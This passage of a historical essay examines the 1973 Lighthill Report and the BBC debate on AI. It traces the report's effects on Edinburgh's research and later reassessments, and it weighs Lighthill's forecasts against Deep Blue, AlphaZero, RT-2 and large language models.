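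Psychologists also contributed a good deal to Freddy. Michie named Harry Barrow, who had trained as one, and James Howe and Stephen Salter, who had been Gregory's colleagues in psychology at Cambridge. Lighthill thought such cooperation was a distraction, and in a 1986 interview he confirmed that he had meant to damp down enthusiasm for it. The Edinburgh team is good evidence that psychologists could help to build a robot, but weaker evidence that they learned much from it, which Lighthill also expected of a bridge between fields.

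### Where they disagreed

The most important disagreement was whether intelligence is a subject of its own, because the answer determined what counted as success. Michie compared AI to aerodynamics, a subject close to Lighthill's expertise in fluids, which most people associate with aeroplanes although it also applies to birds. But aerodynamics had a theory that covered both aeroplanes and birds, while Michie admitted that the theories in existing AI programs described particular domains, such as chess endings or mass spectrometry, and not intelligence itself. McCarthy agreed that AI was "in bad theoretical shape", but neither man thought this meant that there was no theory of intelligence to find.

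The men were closer on general methods than the title of the programme suggests. They all accepted that a program needs knowledge of its subject. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any general method. McCarthy thought one of the general schemes researchers kept inventing would probably prove adequate eventually, though he was tired of hearing that one already had. The evidence available in 1973 could not settle the disagreement, because nobody had built a program with extensive knowledge of many subjects.

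Lighthill and McCarthy also disagreed about how long to wait for results. Lighthill thought that 25 years of disappointing results justified a change of direction, while McCarthy thought the problem was hard enough to explain the slow progress. Both views fit the record, and nobody knew enough about how hard the problem was to choose between them.

Lighthill, Michie and McCarthy also differed over what public money should buy. Lighthill wanted useful machines or knowledge about the brain. Michie offered industry better automation along with a theory of intelligence. McCarthy promised fewer practical benefits. He described AI's contributions to applications as significant but mostly peripheral to its central ideas, and gave the example of LISP, whose most widely borrowed features people could have invented without AI. He thought the reason to pay for the research was to understand intellectual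 mechanisms, and that abandoning it would mean deciding that this was impossible or not worthwhile. His argument left open how much a council should spend and whether to spend it at Edinburgh.

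## How the debate is remembered and how its claims have held up

In the familiar story, Lighthill called for a virtual halt to AI research in Britain and so caused an AI winter, a later name for a period when funding and confidence collapsed. Daniel Crevier tells this story in *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993). Agar noted that professional historians of science have written surprisingly few general histories of AI, so most versions of the story come from people in the field or close to it.

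Lighthill did not ask for a halt or make costed recommendations, and he expected advanced automation (A) and the study of the nervous system (C) to do well. Agar found that the SRC followed this division, funding A and C separately and leaving category B without support. The cut was much narrower than in the familiar story, but it badly affected Michie, whose robot project belonged to category B.

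### The report's effect on Edinburgh

In *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, Michie (1990) dated the end of the Freddy project to February 1973. The SRC did not publish the Lighthill Report until April, so if the report ended the project, it did so while it was still circulating privately. Michie also complained that the full council never formally considered Lighthill's report. In June 1972, the SRC had published a review by its own computing committee, which picked out machine intelligence as one of three long-range topics for increased support. Michie was hardly neutral, but the review makes it plausible that his subject would have received more money without Lighthill.

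American researchers protested too late to save the robot. Nils Nilsson and ten colleagues wrote to Flowers on 16 May, and Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute wrote on 1 June. In December a correspondent named Rutovitz was still looking for a practical case for category B, and suggested a "crawler" that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was planning for Mars.

The university had its own reasons to reorganise. Jim Howe, who took over Gregory's group in 1970 and later ran the AI department for almost 20 years, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the senior staff were still quarrelling, so the university's governing court appointed a committee under Norman Feather to review the subject. In 1974 the committee recommended that Edinburgh keep its AI research but reorganise it. The university created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under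 the logician Bernard Meltzer and put Michie in a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Losing Freddy's funding can't have helped Michie, but the quarrels began before the report.

Research continued in the new department. David Warren developed a version of the logic-based programming language Prolog there, which strongly influenced Japan's large Fifth Generation computing project in the 1980s. The department also began teaching undergraduates. Austin Tate, the only doctoral student who stayed with Michie after the split, recalled in an interview with Vassilis Galanos (Tate and Galanos, 2024) that Edinburgh got a PDP-10 in about 1973 or 1974 and ran it as a national service. This was the American computer, also known as the DEC-10, that Edinburgh's researchers had wanted. Tate said that work on Freddy had not entirely stopped either, as he worked briefly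 on planning its assembly tasks after completing his doctorate in 1975.

British AI research still went through a slump. Howe described a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics that lasted a decade. His department had only four academic staff when the government launched the Alvey Programme, its scheme for advanced information technology, in 1983. Alvey money soon helped raise the number to 15. According to Michie, many trained researchers had gone abroad because they could not find funding at home.

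Tate's career shows why a count of grants would miss part of the damage. In about 1977 he won a grant to continue his planning work, but he turned it down because the field seemed to have lost momentum, and he moved to databases. In 1984 he and his colleagues won funding with almost the same proposal, which he took as a sign that little had happened in the meantime. He blamed Lighthill for much of the lost investment, but he also remembered progress levelling off worldwide. Because the Lighthill Report concerned British grants, it is unlikely to fully explain the worldwide slowdown, even if American funders read it.

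### Did the broadcast change anything?

Freddy had already lost its funding when the BBC recorded the debate, so the broadcast cannot have been the cause. It came before Edinburgh's reorganisation in 1974, but Howe does not mention the programme in his history, and neither does Michie in his 1990 complaint. No known evidence shows that the broadcast changed a decision. Tate had read the report but did not see the programme until 20 or 30 years later. (One student's viewing habits are weak evidence about what the members of a research council watched.)

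The programme may have affected AI's reputation, which would be harder to trace. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Martin Lam, a former civil servant, recalled doing jury service while he sat on a board that advised on research spending. Both groups were reluctant to form a view and grateful to anyone who offered a strong one. He thought Lighthill's report had worked in the same way, especially on the great majority who had not read it. Hearing the general-purpose robot called a mirage on television might have swayed some of them, but Lam did not mention the programme, and nobody has shown that it had this effect.

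The film became much easier to see after Michie's death. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Donald Michie Home Page*, he had asked his colleagues to put it online along with a talk on the early history of AI in Britain. He gave the talk on 28 June 2007, nine days before he died in a car accident. The University of Edinburgh's *BBC TV* dates his request to June 2017, which is therefore probably a mistake for June 2007. If Tate correctly remembers when he first saw the programme, he had access to at least one copy by about 2003.

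Now that anyone can watch the debate, it has become a convenient illustration for stories about failure. Di Tomaso opened his 2021 article by saying that the BBC had televised "the failure of Artificial Intelligence", with Lighthill as the accuser and the other three as defendants. Tate remembered it more warmly, as an attempt by two of the best scientists in the field, Michie and McCarthy, to explain their work to the public. Galanos reminded him that Gregory had also taken part.

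In a December 2025 article for the Royal Society, Bushell linked the report to the current argument about whether AI is a real technological advance or a financial bubble, and pointed out that such doubts are not new. He called the report's impact "seismic" and wrote that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, but he did not mention the broadcast. The comparison with a bubble is loose, because in 1973 a public council was deciding whether to fund a few university laboratories, and Lighthill was not judging whether investors had paid too much for companies.

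### The verdicts of 1982, 1986 and 1990

In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research for the Science and Engineering Research Council, as the SRC had become. They judged Lighthill's report "right for its day" but recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. They were not entirely independent, since Lighthill had thanked both men in the report and Needham had sided with him in the paper symposium.

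Lighthill was less willing to treat the report as no longer relevant. In November 1982 he wrote to the council's chairman, John Kingman, that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". The department's later work partly supports his claim. But the claim also implies that the same researchers would have achieved less if Michie's robot project had continued, which Lighthill could not have known.

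In a 1986 interview titled "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast", Lighthill explained that the biologists he had wanted to separate from computer scientists were neurobiologists. Michie replied that British AI had no neurobiologists at the time. It did have psychologists, who studied perception and thinking, so on Michie's account Lighthill had recommended a separation without quite knowing who was working together.

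In 1990, Lam wrote that Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. Computers still could not read most handwriting, and he knew of no product that recognised continuous speech. The commercial successes were expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow subject. Two of them, XCON and XSEL, had roughly 20,000 to 30,000 rules and helped the American computer manufacturer DEC configure its systems. Lam thought this fitted Lighthill's preference for specialised work very well.

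Lam also found that Lighthill had underestimated how far specialist knowledge could reduce the combinatorial explosion and how well machine translation would do. The European Commission was using Systran, though people had to correct its output. It had once translated "satellite channel" into French as if it meant the English Channel. Lam thought that Lighthill's refusal to accept AI as a field in its own right now looked less sound too.

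Lam claimed that the report could not have been self-fulfilling because so much AI research went on outside Britain. Michie objected that Lighthill had meant to improve the health of British AI, so the subject's survival in America and Japan was no defence. Michie was right to separate Lighthill's forecast for the field from the value of his advice to Britain, because research abroad is evidence only about the forecast.

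In his rejoinder, Lam answered that nobody could test whether British AI would have thrived without Lighthill. He also pointed to the United States, where some analysts had predicted annual AI sales of $4 billion by 1990. Estimates had since fallen to hundreds of millions, and an American newsletter had declared an AI winter there too. In the same set of comments, Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, defended the field by noting that her university had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI. She thought AI's progress was surprisingly good for a field with so few researchers and such a short history. Her point is also relevant to Lighthill's complaint about 25 disappointing years, because a small field does much less work in a year than a large one.

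Lighthill expected the subjects on either side of category B to move apart in the 25 years to 1997. But in 1998 Edinburgh, the university he had most affected, merged its departments of artificial intelligence, cognitive science and computer science into one School of Informatics.

### Why Lighthill took the view he did

Agar and James Fleck explain Lighthill's hostility to category B differently. Fleck, in *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982), saw him as defending established disciplines against a newcomer. There was certainly some resentment at Edinburgh, where, according to Fleck, other departments were busy with teaching and disliked an AI group that did mostly research and got a great deal of publicity. Fleck's reading also fits Lighthill's advice, which would have sent AI's more promising work back to control engineering and psychology.

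Agar thinks Lighthill was applying a principle he had held for decades, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Good evidence from well before 1972 supports this. Lighthill delayed his 1952 paper on aerodynamic noise for 16 months to rewrite it for engine designers. In 1963 he argued that a school of applied mathematics needs close contact with the places that use its work.

Neither explanation fits perfectly. Simulating the cerebellar cortex has no obvious practical use, yet Lighthill approved of it. Michie, by contrast, was keen on practical uses. He and Howe had founded a company in 1969 to sell Edinburgh's programming language, and his colleague Popplestone had a Post Office contract to study how a robot might stack parcels. Agar himself asks whether Lighthill knew about this side of Michie's work or chose to set it aside.

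Agar's account of Lighthill's motives is more convincing because it rests on what Lighthill wrote about other subjects when he had no quarrel with AI. Fleck's account helps explain why so many academics were ready to agree with Lighthill.

### Chess after 1973

McCarthy lost his bet in 1978, when David Levy beat the program Chess 4.7. But in May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, wrote in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it had 480 special-purpose chess chips. It could examine up to about 200 million positions a second and typically looked about 12 moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move.

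Besides speed, Deep Blue needed alpha-beta pruning, a technique that McCarthy had helped to invent in the 1950s, to avoid examining most lines of play. With 35 legal moves at each turn, there are about 3.4 billion billion lines 12 moves long, and Deep Blue would have needed more than 500 years to examine them all. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then considers a second move and finds a reply that wins the opponent a rook for nothing. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies, because the opponent is free to choose the damaging one. If the program always happened to examine the best moves first, it would need to examine only about 3.7 billion lines to look 12 moves ahead, which would take Deep Blue 18 seconds at top speed.

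Deep Blue also had extensive chess knowledge. It scored positions on about 8,000 features, grandmasters helped to prepare its openings, and it could consult a database of 700,000 master games. It resembled Lighthill's own description of a chess program, in which people supplied the knowledge and the computer supplied the speed. He was wrong to suspect that a human player's flexibility and pattern recognition might always defeat such a program. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so it was not evidence for a general-purpose machine.

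McCarthy also complained, in *AI as Sport* (1997), that programmers had pursued competitive success at the expense of science. He compared them to geneticists who spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

A later program, AlphaZero, was much stronger evidence against Lighthill's claim that the intelligence came from people. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It had learned which moves deserved attention. The same method worked for Go and the Japanese game shogi. People had designed the learning method, as Samuel had for his draughts program,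 but they had not told AlphaZero how to play well. These games do, however, have exact rules and a clear result, and a robot tidying a kitchen has neither.

### Robots and general methods since 2000

Lighthill was right to doubt the forecasts he attacked on television. By 2000, nobody had built a robot that could compete with people over a wide range of activities. His claim that such a robot was a "mirage" has held up less well since then.

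*Successful test of humanoid robots at BMW Group Plant Spartanburg* (BMW Group, 2024) reported that a humanoid robot had placed sheet-metal parts in fixtures during a trial of several weeks at the company's American car factory. Michie had hoped that robots with cameras and hands would do this kind of work, while Lighthill had found reports of such robots disenchanting. Lighthill could have classified the work as automation, since it was one task in one industry. So short a trial also gives much less evidence of reliability than the Air Registration Board had demanded for the landing system he admired, though dropping a car part does far less harm than crashing an airliner.

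In *RT-2* (2023), Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more directly whether general knowledge can help a robot. They took models trained on text and pictures from the web and trained them further on recordings of people operating a robot arm. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, the new system succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for its predecessor, which had much less general knowledge. When told that someone needed to hammer a nail, it chose a rock as the hammer. On Lighthill's account, knowledge from unrelated web pages should not have helped a program move objects on a table. However, the robot learned no new movements from the web, and could only apply the recorded ones to new situations. The result is good evidence against Lighthill's view of general methods, but it does not show that any existing robot can replace a person across a wide range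 of work.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a more serious problem for his case, because they come close to the "general-purpose program" that he thought as remote as ever. They draw on a great deal of knowledge about many subjects and pick out what is relevant to a question without searching through every combination of facts. Most of that knowledge comes from text that people wrote, so Lighthill was right that such a program would depend heavily on human knowledge, though wrong that someone would have to prepare it separately for each problem.

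These models have also made his objection to a bridge between A and C look weaker. They are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. The idea came from attempts to model nerve cells, which Lighthill put in category C. Lam noticed in 1990 that computer scientists were getting more use out of neural networks than psychologists were, the opposite of what Lighthill had expected. Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the best-known researchers in the area, was a doctoral student at Edinburgh in the 1970s. The networks only loosely resemble real nerve cells and owe much of their success to faster computers and more data, but they are a very successful general technology that grew out of an idea from the study of the brain.

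McCarthy's side can take only limited credit for this. He had expected researchers to find a good general way to represent everyday knowledge before machines could learn much of it themselves. Neural networks instead learned it from examples, in a form that their designers find hard to interpret. He also wanted AI to explain intellectual mechanisms, but researchers are still much better at building these networks than at explaining how they work.
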